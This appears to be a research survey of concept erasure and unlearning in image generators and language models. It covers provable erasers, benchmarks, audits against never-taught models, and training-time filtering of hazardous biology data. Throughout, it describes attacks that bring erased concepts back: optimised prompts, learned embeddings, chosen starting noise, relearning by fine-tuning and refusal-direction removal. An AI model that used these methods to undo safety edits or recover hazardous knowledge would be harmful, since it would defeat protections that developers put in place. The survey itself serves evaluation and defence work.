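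If r₁ and r₂ are the coordinates of the erased vector, the eraser guarantees that 2r₁ − r₂ is zero for every input, so no input can put information back into that combination at that layer. Whether the surviving coordinate reveals the concept depends on the inputs.

The same is true of full independence. In the earlier example, X is three random binary digits, Z is the first digit, and the eraser keeps the other two. On inputs whose second digit always equals the first, the erased representation reveals Z exactly. An eraser is safe for every distribution only if its output doesn't depend on X.

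There are too many prompts to find the worst case by trying them all. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ prompts of ten tokens. For this reason, *ACE* (2025), which proposes an erasure method for image generators, lists formal verification that a concept is gone as an open problem. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the worst case as the highest success rate among a chosen set of search methods, which can underestimate the true maximum but never exceed it. Even if every search fails, that rules out little more than the prompts tried, though a single success proves that suppression can fail.

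### What a searcher can change

Someone trying to bring a concept back in an image generator can change the words of the prompt, the vectors computed from those words, or the random noise the picture starts from.

| What changes | What the search needs |
|---|---|
| Wording, through paraphrase or role play | The model's replies |
| Wording, through automated optimisation | Usually the weights, although some searches need only replies or a separate text encoder |
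| A learned embedding, which is a vector that takes the place of a word | A way to insert vectors, and the weights of the edited model or a similar one |
| The starting noise | Control over the random start, and the weights of the edited model or a similar one |

Withholding a model's weights does not stop every search. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* separates searches that use the image model from those that work only on the text side, and reports that both kinds can bring concepts back. A service that accepts only text blocks learned embeddings and chosen noise, but one that offers personalisation or image editing may accept them.

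### Three kinds of input on the same image generator

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared these inputs. It used three methods to erase the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplane and dog, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator. ESD is the fine-tuning method from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. UCE uses a formula to edit the layers that connect the text to the picture. Receler also searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model to resist them.

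The test used five plain prompts per class, with 30 random starts each, and an object detector checked the pictures. The table gives the percentage that still contained the erased object. Without erasure, the figure was 96.1 per cent for ordinary prompts and 95.0 per cent for optimised ones. The last two rows use an empty prompt.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
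| Optimised wordings | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embeddings, computed on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embeddings, computed on the edited model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Starting noise, computed on the original model | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Starting noise, computed on the edited model | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

UCE performs better than ESD on ordinary prompts and only slightly worse than Receler. But optimised wordings double UCE's failure rate and leave Receler's unchanged. Receler's advantage is smaller against learned embeddings and disappears against chosen noise. Training against one kind of search evidently protects much less against another.

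Weng and colleagues call the tests that use the original model "black-box" because the searcher never sees the edited weights. But the searcher still has to feed a vector or a noise pattern into the edited model, which a text-only user cannot do, so the first two rows are the relevant ones for such a user.

### Defences trained against searches

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* tests seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. Two of the methods are designed to resist searches for prompts that bring the concept back. RECE repeatedly finds embeddings that regenerate the concept and removes them. STEREO searches for prompts that bring it back, then fine-tunes the model against them. Gradient ascent is simpler and trains the model to make the concept less likely.

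The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. In the fourth column, the original model runs the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. The last column gives the recognition rate for unrelated concepts, which should stay high.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Optimised wordings | Learned embeddings | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
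|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD, text layers only | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

RECE resists optimised wordings almost as well as gradient ascent does, but learned embeddings bring the concept back more than half the time. STEREO resists both, but a model treated with it often completes a picture that the original model started.

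The paper explains the pattern with two mechanisms. Some methods steer the model away from the concept but leave its knowledge of the concept intact, so another input can still reach that knowledge. Others make the model unlikely to draw the concept under any guidance, which resists more searches but harms more of the surrounding knowledge. The last column supports this account, but general damage to the model's drawing ability could also explain the resistance. After STEREO or gradient ascent, the model draws unrelated things recognisably only about half the time, and a model that draws badly in general will also fail to draw the erased concept.

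The damage may be worst for closely related concepts. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) examine STEREO and a similar method, SuMa. They report that existing methods can preserve general scenes but still damage concepts similar to the target, such as Will Smith when the target is Barack Obama. They attribute this mainly to how the methods change the weights after a search, rather than to the search itself. If so, a gentler edit could use the same prompts that the search found.

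*SuMa* (2025) also shows why removing one discovered input is not enough. The researchers repeatedly searched for an embedding that produced the concept and erased what they found. The embeddings from the first four rounds still carried significant information about every concept tested. By the fifth round, the search seemed to have found all such embeddings for famous people, golf balls and Van Gogh's style, but not for several other concepts. Erasing the whole subspace spanned by the first three embeddings worked better, because the model then no longer responded to those found in later rounds. INLP, which erases concepts from representations, has a similar weakness, since each new classifier finds a signal that the previous projection left.

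Li and colleagues report that their search over starting noise brought concepts back more effectively than earlier searches across eight erasure methods. They then built an eraser called CeFlune, which finds the parts of the network that respond most to the concept and retrains only those. Five searches, including their own, succeeded less often on average against CeFlune than against any other erasure method they compared. They designed CeFlune with their own search in mind, so a search designed to defeat CeFlune would be a harder test.

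Weng and colleagues propose a defence that does not change the model's weights. During image generation, it locates the region linked to the concept and replaces that region with fresh noise. In the hardest condition of their benchmark, with starting noise computed on the edited model and an empty prompt, this reduced the failure rate to 35.1 per cent for ESD, 54.4 for UCE and 42.2 for Receler. The abstract describes the reduction as "up to 40%", but these rates are 40 to 58 percentage points lower than without the defence. The searcher did not adapt to the defence, and someone who runs the model privately can leave it out.

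### An audit that changes activations

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues audit concept erasure by changing X inside the generator while leaving the prompt unchanged. They use sparse autoencoders to split X into features, and run the original model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene. They look for features that distinguish the two prompts in the original model but respond less after erasure. They build a fixed direction from 30 such features and add it to the edited model's vectors at every denoising step. As a control, they add a direction built from random features.

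The audit covers six erasure methods and 13 concepts, or 78 combinations. In about a fifth of candidate cases, the edited model still drew the concept from an ordinary prompt. Removing these cases and applying other checks left 67 combinations with enough suppressed pictures to test. A combination counts as recovered if the direction brings the concept back at least 20 percentage points more often than the random direction and passes a statistical test.

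| Type of concept | Recovered | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 26 | 28 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 9 | 20 |
| Artistic styles | 5 | 19 |

The total of 40 is generous because it includes combinations recovered under either of the two rules that Shi and colleagues tried for choosing which layers to edit. One rule alone recovered 22 combinations and the other 37. Shi and colleagues also reused test scenes to make some design choices, and they call the results exploratory.

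A new test suggests that this matters. For cats erased with UCE, the direction had succeeded in 76 per cent of the original test cases. When the direction was fixed in advance and tested on new pictures, it succeeded in 7 of 48 cases, compared with none for the random control. This difference of about 15 points is still an effect, but it is below the 20-point threshold. In a pilot with FLUX, a newer generator, the direction succeeded in 11 of 48 cases and the control in 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

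The detector also gives high scores to pictures that contain only fragments of the concept. Some pictures contained cat fur but no cat, and some bicycle pictures had repeated frames in place of the person the prompt had asked for. Three people judged a sample of the cat pictures and found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20, compared with 1 of 20 controls.

A concept may remain even where the table records a failure to bring it back. The sparse features mostly failed to restore the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, but a simpler direction, the average difference between the original model's vectors for the two kinds of prompt, restored it. The audit, like a probe, therefore can't rule out that another direction may succeed where one has failed.

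### Language models and the format of the question

Changing the format of a question can reveal knowledge in a language model that another format misses. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tested 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and uranium, in two language models. They wrote 100 questions about each concept, half for tuning and half for testing, and asked each one both as a four-option multiple-choice question and as an open question.

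Their own eraser, EMBER, targets the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors, which most erasure methods leave unchanged. It breaks the embeddings down into features that small groups of tokens share, and selects those concentrated on tokens from texts about the concept. A language model then checks that the selected features fit the concept. If feature i is the direction f_i and contributes an amount a_i to a token's embedding e, the edit is

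e′ = e − c · Σ a_i f_i

where the sum covers only the concept's features and c sets the strength. EMBER changes at most 0.14 per cent of the vocabulary for any concept.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score 25. CRISP fine-tunes the model to suppress features associated with the concept. "Similar topics" covers open-ended questions on related subjects, such as other fantasy novels.

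| Method | Concept, multiple choice | Concept, open questions | Similar topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.4 | 67.1 | 79.3 |
| EMBER alone | 45.8 | 35.8 | 71.9 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 4.8 | 43.4 |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9 | 10.8 | 56.0 |
| RMU | 22.8 | 4.2 | 44.9 |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2 | 8.1 | 56.4 |

After CRISP, the model scores only 4.8 per cent on open questions but still recognises some of the right answers to multiple-choice questions, so testing with open questions alone would overstate how much CRISP removed. Adding EMBER lowers the multiple-choice score to near chance but raises the open-question score to 10.8 per cent. The model also answers more questions on similar topics, so CRISP's low score on open questions was probably due in part to wider damage.

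The direction of EMBER's edit matters more than its location. EMBER left multiple-choice accuracy at 45.8 per cent, compared with 69.6 for replacing the same tokens' embeddings with an average vector and 76.9 for adding random noise. After EMBER and a related edit to the feed-forward layers, a Gemma model could still discuss Prince Harry but no longer recognised Harry Potter. With both edits, brief fine-tuning restored accuracy on Llama to only 35 per cent, compared with 70 to 76 for earlier methods.

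However, both formats are fixed tests, and the evaluation does not include an automated search for prompts that would bring the concept back. The edit covers only English tokens, and Suslik and colleagues expect that it would not suppress the concept in other languages, which a user can easily switch to.

Some searches against language models have failed. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) tested an adversarial prompt and an optimised suffix on three erasure methods, including RMU, across five concepts. The average change in accuracy ranged from a fall of 0.06 to a rise of 0.003, so the attacks did not help and sometimes made the model perform worse. But the researchers fitted each suffix to only three questions and expected it to work for every question about the concept, which is demanding. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) found that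 a search that adapts to each reply recovers more from unlearned models than fixed questions or repeated sampling, although their search program also has access to the hidden answer.

No one appears to have published a prompt search against a language model scrubbed with LEACE or any other erasure method that has a proven guarantee. The nearest case is ELM, an erasure method from *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024). ELM has no such guarantee, but probes at the model's layers scored close to chance on the erased material, and 5,000 steps of search failed to find a suffix that made the model answer a question about hazardous biology. This is encouraging, but it covers only one method and one kind of search.

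The proof behind LEACE gives little reason to expect a scrubbed model to resist a search for prompts that bring the concept back. The prompts can differ from the text used to fit the erasers, and later layers can use nonlinear traces of the concept that the erasers leave behind. Scrubbing also damages the model, which would make a failed search harder to interpret, since a model that writes poor text may fail to express the concept for unrelated reasons.

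### Whether the concept was stored, supplied or rebuilt

A successful search may seem to show that the model still contained the concept. Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) make this argument for video generators in *PROBE*. They freeze the edited model's weights and train one new embedding to reproduce clips of the concept generated by the original model. They reason that because the weights never change, whatever the embedding recovers must already have been in them.

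The tests covered three generators, with objects, celebrities and sexual content as the concepts. Every erasure method left the concepts at least partly recoverable, although methods that changed the weights resisted recovery better than those that changed only the input. In some videos, the concept appeared only after the early frames, so a test of only the opening frames would have missed it.

These results show that the edited generators can still produce the concept, but not that they kept it. Xie and colleagues fitted the new embedding to clips that show the concept, so the embedding also carries information about it. Weng and colleagues describe the underlying technique as a way for users to add their own concepts from a few reference images. The embedding could therefore have supplied a concept that the edited model no longer contained.

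An input's size limits how much information it can supply. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carry at most 150 bits. A learned embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers. The starting noise has 16,384, as many as the compressed picture that the model turns it into, so the noise can specify the entire picture. In M-ErasureBench, Receler's failure rate is 14.8 per cent for text prompts, 56.0 per cent for learned embeddings and 94.4 per cent for starting noise. One would expect this rise if the larger inputs supplied the concept, but it doesn't prove that they did, because Receler's training covered only text, which might also explain the rise.

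Another result in that benchmark suggests the same thing. Chosen noise brought the concept back most reliably with an empty prompt, and less often when the prompt named the concept. If the noise already determines the picture, no text is needed to produce the concept, and naming it only activates the erasure.

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) offer a better measure in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*. For nine erasure methods, they took pictures of six erased concepts and found starting noise from which the edited model closely reproduced each picture. Close reproduction alone proves little, because running the drawing process backwards and then forwards would return almost any picture if the process introduced no errors. So they also checked whether the noise was typical of the random noise the model normally starts from. On their scale, 1 means that noise for the erased concept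 is as typical as noise for ordinary photographs, and higher values indicate better erasure. The highest value was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many methods scored about the same as the unedited model.

This is good evidence that the edits left pictures of the concept within the model's normal range. But Rusanovsky and colleagues count anything a model can generate as memory, whether it comes from training on the concept or from generalisation. A generator trained on horses and stripes but never on zebras might still draw a zebra, and by this definition it would remember zebras. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* raises the related difficulty of whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove similar styles, such as Edvard Munch's. If it should not, the model keeps material it could use to imitate Van Gogh.

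Shi and colleagues are more cautious about their audit, because the direction they add comes from the original model. In one check, adding this direction produced the concept even when the prompt did not mention it. They say the edited model may have built the concept from the information they supplied, and that the amount it retained is still unknown. The random control doesn't rule out that possibility, because a random direction supplies no information about the concept.

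Facts in a language model are harder to rebuild from related knowledge, but a search can find them by luck. Suppose a model has completely lost a fictional person's birth city and answers each prompt by naming one of twelve cities at random. A program that tries up to 50 prompts and stops at the right answer will succeed 98.7 per cent of the time. Someone who doesn't know the answer would learn nothing from the replies, because they would name every city about equally often. The success rate of a search that checks its attempts against the hidden answer should therefore be compared with that of random guessing.

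None of these experiments includes a control that runs the same search, with the same budget and reference material, on a model that never learned the concept. Recovery would be evidence that the edited model had kept the concept only if it exceeded what the search recovered from the control model.

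## Comparing an edited model with one that never learned the concept

A model trained in the same way but without the material to be removed serves as a control for prompt searches and also provides a definition of removal. An edited model has lost a concept if no test can distinguish it from a model that never learned the concept.

Guardedness instead compares a probe with a constant guess. A model can meet either standard and fail the other. The CIFAR-10 network retrained without one class would fail a test of linear guardedness, because a linear probe could still recognise that class. LEACE can make linear probes at one layer do no better than a constant guess, while the model's weights still contain everything they did before.

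Training involves chance, so there is no single correct reference model. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) rebuilt their retrained reference from independent draws and measured how far its results on individual facts shifted. At the 90th percentile, the shift was 0.93 nats, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. So a gap smaller than that between an unlearned model and one reference is weak evidence that the unlearned model kept anything.

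### Models whose contents are known

*Compared to What?* checks the tests themselves by applying them to models whose contents are known. The models must later forget 48 of the 108 invented people whose birth cities they learned. Another 48 people serve as controls, and no model ever learns their cities. The experiment uses GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and Qwen3-0.6B, with 596 million, and compares three versions of each:

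- The original model learned all 108 cities.
- The never-taught model started from the same pretrained weights and trained for as many passes, but without the 48 people to be forgotten.
- The suppressed model is the original after NPO on its upper layers only, with the lower layers frozen.

The frozen layers keep everything they encoded about the cities. In some suppressed models only the last block could change, and in others roughly the last quarter.

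Unlearning damages some models' general abilities more than others, so to make them comparable, the paper uses the first checkpoint of each that answers at most 15 per cent of the questions about the forgotten people, keeps at least 80 per cent of the original accuracy on the other people, and predicts ordinary text almost as well as before. Each test gives every forgotten person a score. The table uses AUROC to show how well those scores separate the suppressed models from the never-taught one, with 0.5 meaning no difference.

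| Test | AUROC, both language models |
|---|---|
| Questions in the training wording | 0.52–0.55 |
| Paraphrased questions | 0.51–0.58 |
| Linear probe at the last layer | 0.81–0.89 |
| Final map applied to middle layers | 0.88–1.00 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 |

The first test fails partly because the paper's checkpoints were chosen for answering badly. The paraphrases are better evidence, and their results are hardly any better.

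The fourth test, the logit lens, applies the model's own final map to X at an earlier layer and measures the probability of the right city. Relearning gain is the model's improvement on half of the forgotten people after fine-tuning on the other half. The invented cities follow no pattern, so one half gives no information about the other, and any special gain must come from something already in the weights. The relearning test therefore avoids the weakness of searches that supply the concept along with the input.

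The paper also used LEACE as a known case of linear removal. After LEACE, new probes predicted the city with 0 per cent accuracy, below both chance (8.3 per cent) and probes on the never-taught model (about 10 per cent). This is probably because LEACE equalised the class means on the same people later used to test the probes. If the vectors for a city average to the overall mean and a held-out person from that city lies on one side of it, the remaining people must on average lie on the other. A probe trained on the remaining people associates the city with their side and misclassifies the held-out person.

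A simpler rule gave wrong results on these known cases. It counts a change as specific to the forgotten people if their vectors moved at least 1.5 times as far as the controls' vectors. On GPT-2, LEACE failed this test at every layer, and on Qwen3, a suppressed model passed it at the last block.

### Why probes and relearning can disagree

The next table shows the test results for Qwen3 after ordinary unlearning. NPO could change every layer, while RMU changed three blocks about three-quarters of the way up the model. The figures are again AUROCs against the never-taught model. The relearning range for suppressed models also includes results from GPT-2.

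| Test | Suppressed | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Final map applied to middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

After RMU, linear probes find no more information about the cities than they do in a model that never learned them, but the edited model relearns the cities as readily as the suppressed models do.

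For NPO, the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. With 48 people, an AUROC can differ from 0.5 by about 0.06 by chance, and the probe and relearning figures are nearly the same. The paper relies on a second scale, which runs from 0 for the never-taught model to 1 for a model that has the facts. NPO scores 0.01 to 0.11 on this scale for a probe three-quarters of the way up the model, and 0.70 to 0.84 for relearning. But the paper warns that the relearning scale is unstable when its two ends are close together, and it measured relearning on only one never-taught model. On GPT-2, two NPO runs scored 0.69 and 0.61 on relearning and 0.52 to 0.61 on probes, which is consistent with the paper's conclusion.

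Both results can be true of one model, because a probe reads X while relearning depends on the weights. Suppose a layer takes a vector that identifies a person, multiplies it by a single weight g, and then applies a matrix that stores everyone's city. The right city gets a score of g and the other eleven get 0, so at g = 5 the right city has a probability of 0.93. If unlearning sets g to 0, every city has a probability of 1/12, and no probe can find the city in the layer's output because that output is the same for everyone. But the matrix is still intact. Fine-tuning on half of the people raises g, because that reduces the loss on them, and this also restores the right answers for the other half. A model that was never taught the cities has no such matrix to reconnect.

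Real networks are more complicated, but the paper offers a similar explanation, that the weights may remain close to those that held the facts. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes RMU-style random misdirection as noise that interferes with the model's access to its knowledge. Another possibility is that X still encodes the cities nonlinearly, which the linear probes would miss.

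### Answers that are too unlikely

Unlearning also left a trace in the output probabilities. A never-taught model should not give a person's true city an unusually low probability. On Qwen3, the never-taught model gave the true city an average log-probability of −11.4 nats, while the suppressed models averaged about −70.

Some of this drop is general damage, which can be measured on the 48 control people. The first column of figures shows how far each model's log-probability for the controls' assigned cities fell below the never-taught model's. The second shows how much further the log-probability fell for the forgotten people's cities.

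| Model | Drop for controls, nats | Further drop for forgotten people, nats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed | 10–14 | 9–23 |
| GPT-2, NPO | 16–17 | 8–10 |
| Qwen3, suppressed | 13–21 | 39–44 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 10–15 | 13–32 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1 | 7 |

The extra drop appeared in every unlearned model, including those in which linear probes did not detect the concept. NPO's training objective explains the drop, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of the answer approaches zero. Training therefore continues past the level of a model that never knew the answer. RMU, which does not train on answer probabilities, had the smallest extra drop.

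The test needs only the probability of the right answer and, for comparison, a model that never learned the concept. It could also help an attacker who can see token probabilities. If unlearning makes the true city less likely than the other eleven, the attacker could identify it by picking the least likely city. It is unclear whether this would work, because the measurements cover only the true city.

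In *Compared to What?*, Yang and Yeung found a gap of about 2.82 nats on held-out facts, even in models that passed a comparison with the reference on the training prompts. This gap is three times the variation they measured between retrained references. They also showed that a fixed adjustment to the model's scores can defeat checks that rely only on outputs, so a normal probability does not prove removal.

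These results come from two small models and 48 one-word facts. Apart from one run, NPO met the conditions for comparison on Qwen3 only after the paper relaxed the limit on general damage. RMU barely met them on Qwen3 and never met them on GPT-2. Tests that detect facts hidden by freezing the lower layers may also miss facts hidden in other ways. The experiment does show that passing a probe test and resisting relearning are separate properties.

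### Information shared before and after unlearning

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare an unlearned model with its own earlier version. Their concept Z is whether an example belonged to the forget set. Let X₀ be the original model's representation of the example and X₁ the unlearned model's. The audit splits the information that the two together carry about Z into four parts:

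I(Z; X₀, X₁) = U₀ + U₁ + R + S

U₀ is available only from the original representation, and U₁ only from the new one. R is available from either, and S only from the two in combination. It follows that

I(Z;X₀) = U₀ + R

I(Z;X₁) = U₁ + R

Goel and colleagues call U₀ unlearned knowledge and R residual knowledge. To estimate R, they train a logistic regression on each representation and push the two regressions to make the same predictions. The estimate is the entropy of Z minus the regressions' average loss. It is a lower bound, so a high value shows that information remains, but a low value does not rule that out.

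The table shows their results in bits for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the fictional authors in TOFU. Gradient ascent is gradient difference without the term that preserves performance on the retain set.

| Method | Unlearned, U₀ | Residual, R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
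| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained without the authors | – | 0.002 | – |

The retrained model scores close to zero, as it should. U₀ + R is the information in the original model, which is the same for every method, so all five sums should be equal, but they differ by up to 0.26 bits. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but the individual figures are imprecise.

Residual knowledge helped predict which models would output the forgotten material under attack. One attack fine-tunes the model on a few harmless examples, and the other removes a direction linked to refusal from X. Across three model families, residual knowledge had correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of the first attack and 0.45 to 0.56 with that of the second. A standard test for whether a text was in the training data had weaker correlations, at 0.39 to 0.51 for the first attack and 0.24 to 0.44 for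 the second. Even the highest correlation accounts for about half of the variation in success.

A low score therefore provides only limited reassurance. RMU left the least residual knowledge in this audit, but in *Compared to What?* a model edited with RMU relearned readily. The audit also tests whether an example was in the forget set, not whether the model retains the answer to a question about it.

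Goel and colleagues turned their two classifiers into a filter that declines a query when both assign it to the forget set. For RMU, the filter raised a score for similarity to a retrained model's outputs from 0.72 to 0.83. The filter needs both the original model and the unlearned one, and it protects only a service whose operator keeps it on.

### Erasers and released weights

An eraser attached to a model's activations has the same weakness, since anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about external safeguards in general and concludes that developers of open models must deal with the knowledge itself.

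Merging the eraser into the weights helps only a little. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, then

W(Px + b) = (WP)x + Wb

so the developer can ship the matrix WP, and there is no separate step to delete. But the earlier layers still compute x, and anyone with the weights can train a probe on it. Fine-tuning can also give WP new weights on the directions that P removed.

### Training without the material

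The surest way to get a model that never learned a concept is to leave the material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text about dual-use biology. The strict filter removed every document flagged for containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, 8.42 per cent of the main training set. A milder version had a classifier review flagged documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the total computation and did not reduce performance on unrelated subjects.

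WMDP's biology questions had to be repaired before they could measure what the models knew. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so a model could do far better than chance without knowing any biology. The repaired set leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Each answer was also scored separately, without showing the model the alternatives.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the biology text, more than ten times what earlier post-training safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble X on hazardous text.

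O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much, because anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

Filtering looks much less durable in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical text and measured how much medical fine-tuning a model needed before it predicted research articles as well as an unfiltered model did. They also tested active suppression during pretraining, which follows every 50 ordinary training steps with one that makes the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table shows the results for models with about 1 billion parameters.

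| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 2.09 million | 20 |

Both sets of results can be true because they measure different things. Fine-tuning can quickly teach a model the vocabulary and style of medical articles, which improves its predictions of such text, whereas the biology benchmark tests knowledge of particular facts. The models also differ in size and subject.

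Suppression became more effective with scale. In models with 113 million parameters, it only tripled the fine-tuning needed. Still, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's pretraining tokens, and every method failed during the attacks that Glarou and Jaggi ran. Before any fine-tuning, suppression also overshot the never-taught reference, raising the loss on the right answers to medical questions by 4.09, compared with 1.27 for filtering alone. A model can therefore be further from the reference but slower to relearn.

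### Separating the material during training

Filters make mistakes, and a model learns from whatever they miss. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, therefore keep the unwanted material in training but steer what the model learns from it into weights that they can delete. They reserve one attention head and 64 feed-forward units in each block for this purpose. Examples labelled as unwanted update only these reserved weights. The model processes some examples labelled as harmless with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Examples with uncertain labels update all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

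The method still works when some labels are missing, because unlabelled examples of the unwanted material also tend to update the reserved weights once those weights have begun to specialise. In a test that removed Spanish from a small bilingual model, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. The rest of the model learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, 0.7 per cent as many. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million.

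The next experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Relearning it took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU. The method slowed general learning by about 5 or 6 per cent. The model may resist relearning partly because it is slightly worse overall, since its relearning curve eventually met that of a filtered model whose training was stopped early to match its general performance.

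*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects, with a removable module for each. One training run then yields models with knowledge of different combinations of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing modules gave results close to those of separate models trained on filtered data.

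The modules did better than filtering when half of the data had no labels. Roland and colleagues measure a model's remaining knowledge as the share of normal training that would give the same loss. On the removed subjects, that share was 60 per cent with modules and 85 per cent with filtering. General language skill accounts for part of both figures, so even complete removal would not bring them to zero. Their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect a larger one to recover some knowledge even from filtered models.

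These methods require training from scratch. Jin and colleagues adapt the approach to mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, or experts. They add eight experts to each layer, train them on hazardous text, and train the original experts on general text. They then delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU. In Qwen3.5, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent. After another 250 million tokens of general training, it was 42.8 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent for RMU alone.

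That comparison does not show what a user could recover from the released model. The new experts were back in place during the further training, so they could absorb what the model relearned, and Jin and colleagues then deleted them again. A user would have only the version without them. In some models, the cleanup also causes much of the drop in accuracy. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered accuracy only from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, and the RMU cleanup lowered it to 29.6. Further training raised it to 55.0.

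Separation can also preserve useful information that comes with an unwanted concept. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an image generator with one detachable branch for restricted concepts and another for properties such as lighting, pose and colour. In a toy version, only the restricted digits, 5 to 9, appear in thick strokes in the training data. With the restricted branch detached, the model did not draw those digits, but it did draw thick versions of 0 to 4, which were not in its training data.

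In the photograph experiments, 131 dog-related classes were permitted and 869 other classes were restricted. For one of the two architectures tested, a classifier recognised the requested class as follows.

| Training | Permitted classes | Restricted classes |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 83% | 56% |
| Permitted data only | 79% | 0% |
| All data, restricted branch detached | 91% | 0% |

The developer has to know the restricted concepts before training begins, and the shared branch keeps any information about them that the split leaves there. The detached model scored 0.22 and the model trained only on permitted data scored 0.05 on a measure of how much of the variety in real restricted images a model can reproduce.

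### Tendencies and supplied material

Leaving material out of the training data seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request.

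A model that never learned a concept can still use information about it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked each one with and without a passage that contained the answer. Models trained on filtered data did well when given the passage. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models with deleted weights. Circuit breaking complements filtering because it made it harder for a model to use the passage. However, none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt.
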